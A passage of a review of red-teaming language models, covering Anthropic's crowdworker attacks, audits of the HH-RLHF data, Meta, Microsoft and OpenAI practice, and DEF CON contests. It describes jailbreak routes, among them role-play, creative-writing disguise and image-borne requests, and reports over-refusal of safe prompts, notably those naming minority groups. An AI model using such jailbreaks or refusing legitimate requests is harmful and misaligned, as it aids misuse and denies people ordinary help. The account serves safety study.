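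For about five weeks, Anthropic retrained its chatbots roughly weekly and sent the new versions back to the workers, much as Wallace and colleagues had done over 20 rounds. But it did this only for helpfulness. Of the 44,000 red-teaming comparisons used in training, 42,000 came from the original prompted chatbot and 2,000 from rejection sampling. The red-teaming data was therefore close to what Wallace's workers produced against a fixed model, which was worse than what they produced against a model that was updated between rounds. Anthropic did not test whether more rounds of attacks would have improved its own data.

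### Which chatbots were hardest to attack

Ganguli and colleagues measured the attacks' success by the workers' own ratings and by the lowest score the preference model gave any of the chatbot's answers in a conversation. Rejection sampling was the most effective defence by the workers' ratings. The researchers had the impression that chatbots that used it were often harmless because they were evasive.

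The study's best-known result is that the RLHF chatbots became harder to attack as they grew, as measured by the preference model's scores, and that the largest matched rejection sampling. But the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The preference model's scores are a poor measure here because the RLHF chatbots were trained to maximize them, so they should score well whether or not people find them safer. The trend in the scores was not simply due to differences between workers, since it remained in a reanalysis that adjusted for each worker's skill and for how harmful their plans were.

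The prompted chatbots were no harder to attack than the plain ones, by the workers' ratings. Anthropic's earlier tests, which used a fixed list of prompts, had suggested that prompting made chatbots less toxic, especially large ones, so a developer relying on those tests would have overestimated this safeguard. Ganguli and colleagues suspected that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than attacks by a person who can keep trying over several messages.

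These were live attacks on the finished chatbots, which makes them a harder test than the one Xu and colleagues gave their best classifier in 2020. But the attackers came from the same pool and followed the same instructions as those who supplied the training data, so the results mostly measure robustness to similar attacks. Bai and colleagues provide a little evidence about unfamiliar attacks. Their preference model gave markedly lower scores to replies in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data that Xu's workers had labelled harmful. The model could therefore detect harm in another team's conversations, though this is easier than never producing a harmful reply.

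Bai and colleagues found that chatbots trained only on the helpfulness comparisons were far easier to attack than those also trained on the crowd's attacks, which is the clearest sign that the attacks were useful. They did not try training on harmful requests written by people who weren't trying to outwit a chatbot, a comparison that Dinan and colleagues had made in 2019. Any examples of harmful requests might therefore have produced the improvement.

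### Disagreement about what counts as a success

The workers considered about 35% of their attacks successful. To check these ratings, Anthropic had three reviewers rate each of 500 attacks on the largest prompted chatbot and 500 on the largest RLHF chatbot. It measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which shows how much raters agree beyond chance and has a maximum of 1. Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers was only 0.32 on the five-point scale. Counting ratings of 3 or 4 as successes and all others as failures raised it to 0.49.

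By a rough calculation, a kappa of 0.49 means that two raters would disagree about the success of nearly one attack in four. If each rater calls 35% of attacks successful, they will agree by chance 54.5% of the time (0.35² + 0.65²). The kappa puts their actual agreement 49% of the way from that figure to 100%, or at about 77%.

Agreement rose to 0.55 when the researchers left out the attackers' own ratings, so attackers seem to have judged their work somewhat differently from other raters. The researchers did not report whether the attackers were more generous or stricter.

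The crowdworkers' choices between two answers were also noisy. On about 320 test comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The largest preference model was trained on the workers' choices but agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. Individual mistakes presumably partly cancel out when a model learns from thousands of choices.

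Some workers asked the model for instructions for making bombs or drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether those workers could tell working instructions from nonsense. The researchers suggested bringing in organizations that specialize in such subjects.

### Fifty prolific workers

About 50 of the 324 workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of around 620 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else. The dataset therefore reflects the habits of a group not much larger than a big internal team. Of the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey, none was under 25 and 82% were white.

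The way workers were paid may have reduced the variety further. Mechanical Turk workers earned a fixed amount for each set of conversations, so faster workers earned more. Some wrote a template sentence and swapped words in and out of it, which produced many attacks with little thought.

Reviewers also sorted the sample of 1,000 attacks by topic. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying and cheating, and bullying. Attacks about lying and cheating succeeded more often than the others in this group, perhaps because they were subtler. Of the 20 categories, many attacks fit only "Other". Across the whole dataset, the researchers also found a few unexpected groups of attacks, including questions about animal cruelty and subtle attempts to obtain misinformation. Another 916 attacks tried to extract personal information. Before publishing the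 data, Anthropic removed whatever its filter caught, even though the chatbots had made up at least some of the addresses they gave.

None of the attacks asked for harmful computer code, although the models' training data included Python. Ganguli and colleagues thought that more expert testers or a hint in the instructions might have produced such requests. They had kept the instructions vague to encourage creativity, and were unsure how specific to make them.

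### What Anthropic's own staff found

Anthropic's staff also attacked the models informally and found successful types of attack missing from the published data. In one type, the tester asked an RLHF chatbot to play a malevolent character, and the chatbot's helpfulness led it to produce offensive text. This is a rare case of a crowd and insiders attacking the same company's models in the same period, and it shows that tens of thousands of crowdsourced attacks can miss a class of weakness.

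The study gives only limited evidence about whether employees or crowdworkers are better at finding weaknesses. Ganguli and colleagues did not report how many employees took part, how long they spent or how often they failed. The employees could choose their target and knew how it had been trained, while crowdworkers did not know which chatbot they had been given. Only a fifth of the crowd's attacks were on RLHF chatbots, and just 3,081 were on the largest of these. The researchers also did not list what the crowd found and employees missed, so the comparison covers only what the crowd missed. Nor did they test whether training on the role-play attacks would have made a chatbot safer.

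### What the attacks cost

Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per attack. If 35% of attacks succeed, each success costs roughly $4.30 to $5.40. At these rates, all 38,961 attacks would cost between $58,000 and $74,000, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure of at least $60,000 for the crowdworkers.

Anthropic estimated that engineers' time and computing brought the total cost to at least ten times the crowdworkers' wages. That implies at least $600,000, or about $15 per attack and $44 per successful attack.

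| | Per attack | Per self-rated success |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers' pay | $1.50 to $1.90 | $4.30 to $5.40 |
| With engineering and computing | at least $15 | at least $44 |

The cost per successful attack differs from the cost of a useful training example. A hundred versions of one fill-in-the-blank sentence count as a hundred attacks, so the figure understates the cost of varied attacks. But a failed attack still supplied comparisons for the preference model. A typical conversation contained about four, so each comparison cost around 40 to 50 cents in wages.

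Anthropic did not publish what its employees' attacks cost, so these figures don't show which group was better value. The crowdworkers' price was low partly because they could finish at least ten conversations an hour, which leaves six minutes or less for each one. Their work therefore differs from that of an employee who spends a day on one weakness.

### Protecting the workers

Before designing the task, the researchers interviewed people who had managed the safety of content moderators. They clearly warned workers about what they might read, let them avoid any topic they found upsetting and encouraged regular breaks. Reviewers had less control because they read attacks that other people had written. For reviewing, Anthropic used only Upwork workers it knew well, paid them at least $20 an hour so that nobody had to rush, and let them skip a conversation after previewing it. The reviewers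 shared a chat channel with the research staff.

In an optional survey, reviewers rated their feelings after the work on a scale from 0 to 4. "Attentive" had the highest average, at 1.73, while "upset" averaged 0.31. Only 15 reviewers took part, submitting 49 responses, and those who disliked the work may have quit or skipped the survey. The published ratings do not cover the people who wrote the attacks.

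### How good attacks made poor lessons

Always picking the more harmful answer suited red-teaming because it let workers make a conversation as harmful as they could. Bai and colleagues concluded that this rule was a mistake for training. After the first message, the conversation had usually become harmful, and both new answers came from a chatbot that was already cooperating. The preference model's training data therefore contained many examples of what to avoid but few thoughtful replies to harmful requests.

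Refusing was therefore the easiest way to score well. Early RLHF chatbots refused too often and gave stock answers to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had risen to the top of the range in the crowd's data, while their helpfulness scores remained ordinary. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved this.

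Bai and colleagues wanted a chatbot that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it, which they compared to a hostage negotiator. They advised other developers to have workers pick the best answer instead. But in early trials, workers who had to provoke harm while choosing the least harmful answer became confused and made mistakes. A developer could avoid this by having one group write the attacks and another judge the answers.

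In *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022, Anthropic still used human choices for helpfulness but had a language model, instead of people, provide the feedback on harmlessness.

### Audits of the published comparisons

Anthropic published the helpfulness and red-teaming comparisons together as the Helpful and Harmless dataset, often called HH-RLHF. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues report that other researchers have used it to train more than 200 models. They read about 4,200 of the answers that the dataset marks as the less harmful of a pair. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the chatbot declined for good reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the chatbot was confused or wrote nonsense, and 43.7% were harmful.

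These figures are approximate, because the auditors did the labelling themselves and reached a kappa of only 0.50 on a sample they labelled twice. But the labels are unlikely to be so wrong that most of the answers were actually acceptable, and the result is what one would expect from workers choosing between two answers in a conversation that was already going badly.

A preference model can still learn from a bad answer paired with a worse one, since it needs only their ranking. Training a model to copy the preferred answers is riskier. Anthropic warned in a notice, quoted in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), that training chatbots on the data "is likely to lead to harmful models". Researchers still used the data this way, and Chehbouni and colleagues tested the effect on three small, older models that had little or no previous safety training. They trained each model first to imitate the preferred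 answers and then to favour them over the rejected ones.

| Model | Training data | Refused unsafe prompts | Refused safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness and red-teaming | 61.2% | 33.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness and red-teaming | 44.2% | 16.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 1.0% | 0.1% |
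| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness and red-teaming | 62.5% | 26.0% |

The red-teaming data made all three models refuse more, which supports Anthropic's finding that it improved safety. But the models also over-refused severely, rejecting one safe prompt for every two or three unsafe ones. Some of the apparent safety was confusion, because the test looked for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted a model that apologized for not understanding a question as refusing it. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's answers after training on the full dataset and in 0.1% after training on helpfulness alone.

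Over-refusal also varied by group. GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with the word "young" and 20% of those with "older". This is probably because crowdworkers used words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" more often in red-teaming prompts, and "old" and "young" more often in requests for help. A model trained on such data can easily learn to treat a group's name as a sign that a prompt is harmful.

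Ordinary and harmful prompts differ enough to make such shortcuts tempting. Bai and colleagues built a detector that measured how unusual a prompt was compared with ordinary requests. With only ten harmful examples to learn from, it could pick the harmful prompt from a pair of one harmful and one ordinary prompt about 94% of the time.

When Chehbouni and colleagues removed every conversation whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms, GPT-2 refused fewer safe prompts (23% instead of 34%) but also fewer unsafe ones (49% instead of 61%). Pythia refused slightly more safe prompts than before. Deleting the problematic examples is therefore not a complete remedy. The usual remedy for over-refusal, adding harmless questions that resemble attacks, might work better, but Chehbouni and colleagues did not test it.

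### Cleaning the data in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have tried to correct the labels but disagree widely on how many are wrong. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, had a language model compare randomly chosen pairs with similar ones, and it classified 14.9% of the chosen pairs as faulty. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of labels that conflicted with a preference model's output, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimated the error rate at 39%. All three figures cover the whole dataset, most of which concerns helpfulness. They differ partly because many pairs have no clearly right answer. Anthropic's researchers disagreed with their own workers 37% of the time, and when Song and colleagues had models from three companies judge pairs from the test set, the models all agreed on only 48% of them.

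Correcting the labels has helped only slightly. *RLTHF* found that reversing the disputed 25% had a net positive effect. Song and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model, on the original data and on a repaired version. The repairs raised the share of test pairs in which the model favoured the human-chosen answer from 68.5% to 69.0%. On 142 test pairs whose labels they had reversed, the model trained on the best cleaned version scored 72.5%, compared with 69.0% for the model trained on the original. Both experiments measured preferences between answers, not whether the retrained model was harder to attack.

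In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used a much stricter filter. From 49,388 pairs with a single user message, they kept only those in which a language model judged the preferred answer safe and the rejected one unsafe. This left 3,969 pairs, or 8%, mainly because 87.2% of the rejected answers were already safe. The sample is larger than Anthropic's entire set of red-teaming comparisons, so many of the pairs must come from the helpfulness data, where a rejected answer is usually just less useful. The 8% is therefore not a measure of how much of the crowd's red-teaming was useful. Kumar and colleagues trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on the remaining pairs and cleaned data from another source. Because all their experiments used the cleaned data, they could not tell how much the cleaning itself had improved safety.

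## Internal teams and invited experts at Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI

Starting in 2023, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published accounts of red-teaming that relied less on anonymous crowdworkers and more on employees, contractors and invited experts. These testers attacked successive versions of a model before its release, so the companies could use the findings to train it further. Anthropic had barely used its crowdworkers' attacks this way in 2022. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own summaries.

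### Meta's 350 testers

More than 350 people red-teamed Meta's open model Llama 2 during its development, according to *Llama 2* (2023). They were Meta employees, contract workers and staff of outside vendors. Some specialized in cybersecurity, election fraud, civil rights, law or creative writing. Meta did not report how many people belonged to each group or which problems each group found.

Each tester joined a subteam that focused on one kind of harm or one technique. Meta defined the kinds of harm but showed testers only a few examples. After each conversation, the tester labelled the harm and rated its seriousness on a five-point scale. Difficult areas are harder to neglect when subteams are fixed than when testers choose their own topics, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did.

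The testers' comments were often more informative than a success rate. Early versions of the model gave harmful answers with no sign of recognizing a problem. Slightly later versions called the request inappropriate but answered it anyway. A success rate would count both as failures, although the later versions were closer to refusing. Testers also noticed that a creative-writing task or cheerful, positive wording could hide a harmful purpose from the early versions.

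Meta used the conversations for fine-tuning and for training its preference models. One of its ways to get good answers for fine-tuning was to have the model write them itself:

1. Meta put an instruction in front of a harmful prompt, telling the model that it was a safe and responsible assistant.
2. The model wrote an answer, which was usually safer than its normal one.
3. Meta fine-tuned the model on the prompt and the safer answer, leaving out the instruction, so that the model would learn to answer that way without being told.

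The method worked better when prompts were labelled by the kind of harm. For a prompt about misinformation, for example, the instruction could be to correct the false claim and then give evidence. But the method also made some good answers vaguer, so Meta kept a new answer only if a preference model scored it as safer than the original. Anthropic's crowdsourcing had produced few good answers to harmful requests, and this method was a cheap way to produce more.

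### Harmful answers per person per hour

Meta measured progress by how many prompts per hour of a tester's work drew a violating answer. For the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of attacks and retraining. The average time a tester needed to find a violation rose from about 33 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes.

Like Redwood Research's time to failure, this measure reflects an attacker's effort, but it depends on the testers as much as on the model. Xu's crowdworkers got better with practice, and Meta's testers may have too. If practice had doubled their speed by the last round, they would have found 3.6 violations an hour had they still been testing the original model. A result of 0.45 would then mean that the model had become eight times as hard to attack, not four.

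The error can also go the other way, making the improvement look larger than it was. If the last round included many newcomers who worked half as fast, they would have found only 0.9 violations an hour in the original model, and the real improvement would be twofold. Testers may also have moved on to longer conversations, which take more time whatever the model does. Meta did not report whether the same people took part in each round or how many hours they worked. It could have separated changes in the testers from changes in the model by secretly giving some testers the old model in every round, much as Anthropic randomly assigned its crowdworkers to different chatbots.

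The rate also counts mild and severe violations equally, so the remaining violations, at 0.45 an hour, could have been more or less serious than the earlier ones.

Meta's second measure was the share of successful attacks from earlier rounds that no longer worked on a new version of the model, which averaged 90%. Because Meta trained on data from those rounds, this partly tests whether the model learned from that data.

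Good results on a fixed list of prompts were also misleading. On ToxiGen, a test for hateful text about particular groups, the Llama 2 chat models gave toxic answers about 0% of the time. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) used an automated attacker to search for new prompts and found 196 that drew toxic answers from the 7-billion-parameter model. This is a count rather than a rate, but it shows that the fixed list had missed a weakness.

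Adding safety data also made Llama 2 refuse more harmless prompts. Even when Meta used all its safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts chosen because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack". Meta did not separate the effect of the red team's data from the effect of its other safety data.

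### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

Microsoft released Phi-3, a family of small models that includes one able to run on a smartphone, in April 2024. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, describe how one team trained the models to be safer while a separate red team attacked them. They call the process a "break-fix" cycle:

1. The training team assembles safety data.
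2. It trains the model on this data, mixed with ordinary examples of good answers.
3. It tests several versions automatically and picks the most promising.
4. The red team attacks that version.
5. The weaknesses found in steps 3 and 4 determine what safety data to add, and the cycle starts again.

The first batch of data came partly from crowdworkers and included Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. Microsoft improved the public data in several ways, such as having GPT-4 write new answers, which avoids copying the poor ones that Chehbouni and colleagues found in Anthropic's data. Microsoft then created its own examples for weaknesses the red team had reported. It made some into prompts with good answers and others into ranked pairs for direct preference optimization, choosing whichever format worked better for each weakness. Direct preference optimization trains a model on people's or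 models' preferences without a separate preference model.

The red team imitated users who simply asked for harmful content and users who tried common jailbreaks. Both kinds made some attempts in a single message and others over five or eight messages. Microsoft's tool PyRIT automated most of these attacks and scored the answers, and staff checked the scores by hand. The team chose its topics from company policy rather than the training data, so it could find problems the training team had not prepared for.

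Haider and colleagues mention "several rounds" of the cycle but don't say how many, so readers can't tell how much each round contributed or whether the benefits were levelling off. Wallace and colleagues were able to tell after 20 rounds.

When tested on a set of the red team's prompts, Microsoft's finished models gave 75% fewer harmful answers across several kinds of harm than the versions without safety training. Meta's hourly rate also fell by 75%, but this is a coincidence, because Meta measured live attacks instead. The red team had influenced Microsoft's training data, and Microsoft did not report keeping the test prompts out of training, so its result is at best evidence of robustness to similar attacks.

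In another test, Microsoft had language models simulate conversations with an attacker, and GPT-4 judged the answers. The Phi-3 models failed the jailbreak part 10.7% to 12.3% of the time, compared with 11.4% to 15.6% for three models from other companies. On this measure, the Phi-3 models were not much safer than their competitors, though break-fix training may have greatly improved them.

Microsoft measured over-refusal with XSTest, a public set of 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that often look harmful.

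| Model | Refused harmful prompts | Refused harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 7B (Google) | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Phi-2 (Microsoft's previous model) | 1.5% | 0.4% |

These results are for finished models, so they do not show how much the cycle itself increased over-refusal. Phi-2 refused almost nothing, which suggests that safety training as a whole increased over-refusal considerably. Such a large increase was avoidable, since Llama 3 refused slightly more harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium but only six of the 250 harmless ones, compared with Phi-3-medium's 31.

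In August 2024, Microsoft announced the Phi-3.5 models, which handled more languages than their predecessors. Fluent speakers attacked one of the models by hand in Chinese, Dutch, Spanish and English. Although its safety training had been only in English, the model usually refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks in all four languages. Role-play over several messages worked better, producing hate speech, fake news, and sexual and violent content in every language. Anthropic's staff had reported success with a type of role-play two years earlier.

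### Findings that training cannot fix

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products, and Bullwinkel and colleagues described what it learned. Some of the team's most serious findings were of no use as safety training data. In one video-processing product, an outdated component let an attacker upload a malicious file and possibly reach Microsoft's internal systems. Retraining a model would not have fixed this flaw, which required updating the component and cutting it off from the network.

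Other findings showed gaps in the training data. One model usually refused harmful requests when they were typed but often obeyed them when they appeared in an image, so its safety training evidently had not carried over to images.

The team found that simple, handwritten attacks often worked as well as computer-optimized ones, and sometimes better. Optimized attacks usually require full access to the model, which outsiders rarely have. The finding means that outsiders' methods are often strong enough for crowdsourced red-teaming, but also that real attackers need little expertise.

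Many failures involve no attacker. Microsoft's red team tested how chatbots responded to people who were grieving or considering self-harm. It also asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without specifying their gender, produced 50 images per prompt and labelled them by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user receives it by accident than when an attacker extracts it. A red team that rewards only successful jailbreaks would miss these cases, leaving them out of the training data built from its findings.

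Language models could judge hate speech and sexual content reliably enough, but not answers about medicine, cybersecurity or weapons. The red team had to consult specialists for those. Anthropic had run into the same problem with its crowdworkers in 2022.

### How OpenAI chooses and briefs experts

OpenAI has invited outside experts to attack its models since 2022, when it tested the image generator DALL-E 2. As Ahmad and colleagues explain, employees first decide which risks to examine, based on early test results, past policy problems and the ways people are likely to use the product. They then look for people with relevant knowledge or experience. For GPT-4 the priorities included natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously, while for DALL-E 3 they included misinformation and bias. The experts can add to the list once they start, but the employees' initial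 choices still matter because a company is unlikely to invite an expert on a danger that none of its employees has considered.

Which version of the model the experts attack also affects what they find.

| Version | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | Shows what the model can do and informs the first safety training | Harder to use and unlike the final product |
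| Model with some safeguards | Tests refusals while there is time for more training | Still unlike the final product |
| Unreleased model with its main safeguards | Tests refusals and filters together | May lack measures such as account bans |
| Released product | Tests everything that users encounter | Users already have access |

Early findings leave the most time for training, but later changes may make them irrelevant.

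OpenAI gives experts open-ended instructions when it wants to discover unfamiliar risks, and fixed topics and report formats when it wants data that is easy to compare. Among the interfaces experts use, an ordinary chat window encourages exploration, a labelling tool that shows several answers side by side produces tidier data, and API access lets experts run many attacks at once.

Ahmad and colleagues give more detail on how findings become repeatable tests than on how they become training data. Experts testing DALL-E 3 found gaps in how it handled misinformation, sexual content and self-harm. GPT-4 then wrote variations on their prompts, and a second system based on GPT-4 checked whether the language model that passed requests to DALL-E 3 refused or adequately rewrote each prompt that broke the rules. OpenAI could repeat this test on later versions without recruiting the experts again.

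Some red-teaming findings concern more than whether a model should answer or refuse. Testers of GPT-4o, which can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI used their recordings to develop safeguards and tests that detect when the model departs from its assigned voice. The testers' varied accents also helped OpenAI check whether the model worked equally well for different speakers.

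Invited experts are expensive, their findings describe a model that may soon change, and early access can give them an unfair advantage in their own research or business. As models improve, fewer people will know enough to judge the models' most dangerous answers.

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes another source of attacks, a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. OpenAI rewarded the model for attacks that succeeded and for attacks that differed from its previous attempts. Earlier automated attackers had tended to repeat familiar attacks or invent new ones that failed. OpenAI planned to use the results to test its models and make them safer.

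### GPT-6 Astra and automated attackers

By 2026, automated attackers had become a central part of OpenAI's safety training. The company released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, after delaying parts of the model's development and release to strengthen safeguards. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human help.

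OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of successful attacks fell by about four fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. An 8.5% failure rate still matters if attackers can keep trying. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to work, Astra would withstand ten attempts in a row about 41% of the time (0.915^10), and GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.5% of the time.

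OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how the company builds such tests. Automated attackers, including one called GPT-Red, were instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models and wrote a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, so those models were bound to do badly. Xu's 2020 test similarly favoured the newest system. If the 91.5% comes from prompts of this kind, part of the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is due to the choice of prompts.

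OpenAI tried to test robustness to new attacks. An attacker that had supplied no training data wrote half of the prompts in each fixed set. In another test, automated attackers based on internal red-teaming exercises held conversations with the model and changed their approach after each answer. These attackers had not contributed to training either, and OpenAI described them as quite different from those that had. A model passed only if it resisted every attempt the attacker was allowed. Astra did better than earlier models, which is stronger evidence of general improvement than Meta or Microsoft provided. However, the attackers were OpenAI's own, so the test may miss the same weaknesses as the training.

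OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra against prompt injection. The share of these attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so about one eighteenth as many succeeded. GPT-Red also generated the test attacks, so the result may largely reflect robustness to attacks like those used in training. For an outside check, OpenAI turned to Gray Swan, a security company that also runs prize competitions for attackers.

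Before release, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that they no longer worked. Such regression tests, like Meta's check of old attacks, can catch a weakness that returns when a developer changes the model. OpenAI also ran another round of tests with its latest automated attackers to look for new weaknesses.

People still contributed to the testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions internal and external jailbreak testing and says that Astra responded more safely to difficult requests drawn from users' chats and human red-teaming. Astra also refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI expected the product's overall safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work.

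OpenAI credits "new training techniques" for the improvement in refusals. It did not publish an experiment that removed one source of attacks at a time, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from GPT-Red, employees, invited experts or better use of the same data. Astra is also more capable than its predecessor, which may have helped it recognize disguised requests.

### A setback in GPT-6.2

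The improvement did not fully carry over to OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, which launched on November 17, 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI companies' safety documents, reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that OpenAI observed the new models were worse at resisting jailbreaks and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. The 91.5% figure therefore applies to GPT-6 Astra, not to its successor.

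Invited experts at SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, found one of the problems after receiving early access on October 26. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing a version without the separate biological safety classifiers, using requests for help with evading screening. The model rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the same test. Versions with all the planned safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers would have protected users even if nobody had noticed the problem.

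Testing the complete product would have hidden this weakness, which shows the advantage of giving outsiders a version with some safeguards switched off. SecureBio received updated versions on November 6, only a week after its preliminary findings on October 30. But the versions it tested shared the same underlying model, so the fix may have been a change to the model's instructions or settings rather than training on the findings.

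### Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance

Microsoft's internal AI red team, which dates from 2018, was one of the longest-established, but the company decided that it needed more outside help. On July 27, 2026, team member Siva Kumar (2026) announced the External Red Team Alliance in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. His reason was that many of the most serious failures require specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge that "no single internal team can fully replicate on its own".

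Through the alliance, Microsoft gave unconditional grants to 18 university research groups on six continents, and it is building a network of specialists who will take part directly in its red-teaming. Pistorius (2026), in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*, reports a $25,000 gift to a group at the University of Washington, and NYU (2026) announced the same amount for one of its own groups. If all 18 groups received that much, the total would be $450,000.

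Because the gifts are unrestricted, the universities do not have to give Microsoft any attacks or training data. This protects their independence but makes the effect on Microsoft's models hard to predict. The specialist network is more likely to supply usable findings, though Microsoft has not yet published results from it.

The announcement is partly publicity, but in it Microsoft also admits a limit of its own team, and the team's earlier work supports this. Bullwinkel and colleagues needed specialists to judge technical answers, and the Phi-3.5 tests required fluent speakers, so hiring more generalists would not fill these gaps. The Phi-3.5 tests covered four widely spoken languages, and Haider and colleagues warned that English safety training might not work as well in languages with less training data.

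A large crowd would not necessarily close these gaps either. Microsoft is looking for people with particular knowledge, which favors inviting experts over an open call to anonymous crowdworkers. Anthropic takes a different approach and pays outsiders bounties for the weaknesses they find. For harms that depend on local language and customs, however, the relevant experts may be ordinary speakers and members of the affected groups, whom a company can recruit in much larger numbers than virologists.

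## Volunteers, native speakers and affected groups as testers

People who speak other languages or have different life experiences might find failures that a developer's staff miss. Earlier crowdsourced red-teaming hardly tested this idea. Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers, for example, all lived in the United States. From 2023 onwards, organizers recruited volunteers at a hacker convention, native speakers across Asia and members of a stereotyped group. Most of the resulting evidence concerns whether such testers find different failures, with far less on whether training on their findings makes a model safer.

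### Fifty minutes at DEF CON

In August 2023, at the DEF CON hackers' convention in Las Vegas, 2,244 people attacked chatbots in the Generative Red Team Challenge. SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence organized the event with White House support. The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that participants ranged from professional red-teamers to children who could not program.

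*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that participants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks. They could try to make the chatbot reveal a hidden credit card number, get a sum wrong, claim to be human or invent a law. When participants thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation for grading. For many of the misinformation tasks, graders had to be able to check the falsehood on Wikipedia. This gave them a clear standard but excluded false claims about subjects too local or obscure for Wikipedia to cover.

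The organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 17,469 conversations, of which participants submitted 6,384 and graders accepted 2,702. The slides give an acceptance rate of 45.39%, but 2,702 is 42.3% of 6,384. Some submissions may not yet have been graded, which could explain the difference. The success rate across all conversations was 15.5%.

As in Anthropic's crowd, a few people were far more productive than the rest. The average participant had 1.2 submissions accepted, while the three winners averaged 19. Graders accepted 81% of what the winners submitted.

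Participants also divided their conversations unevenly among the tasks. The task about a hidden credit card number drew 2,350 conversations, and the one about faulty sums drew 1,668. Only 414 conversations, or 2.4%, went to the single task about languages other than English. Another 275 went to misinformation about citizens' rights, and 191 to unequal treatment of minority and majority groups. Some participants may have had relevant knowledge, but a short contest with a free choice of tasks gave them little reason to use it.

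The chatbots were fairly hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easy to lead into false statements, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*. According to the summary of the organizers' final report, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the most successful approaches, such as role play, storytelling and speaking with authority, were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. The organizers concluded that users may steer a chatbot towards the answer they want to hear without meaning to.

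This finding is useful, but the event does not show that volunteers found anything the companies' own red teams had missed, because the organizers did not have those teams attempt the same tasks. Outside researchers also cannot use the published conversations to compare companies, because the conversations do not identify whose model was responding. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, and others supplied systems with extra safety layers.

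A follow-up event in 2024 asked more of each tester. Reports of flaws in OLMo, an open model, had to describe behaviour outside the model's intended purpose and scope. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 participants wrote 200 reports and received $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

An event open to everyone will not necessarily attract a varied group. Google Research's *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* invited people anywhere to look for prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. In the first round, over 70% of participants were in North America and Europe, and none were in Africa. The organizers then ran a second round in Sub-Saharan Africa, with events to reach local communities.

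### Local stereotypes in nine Asian countries

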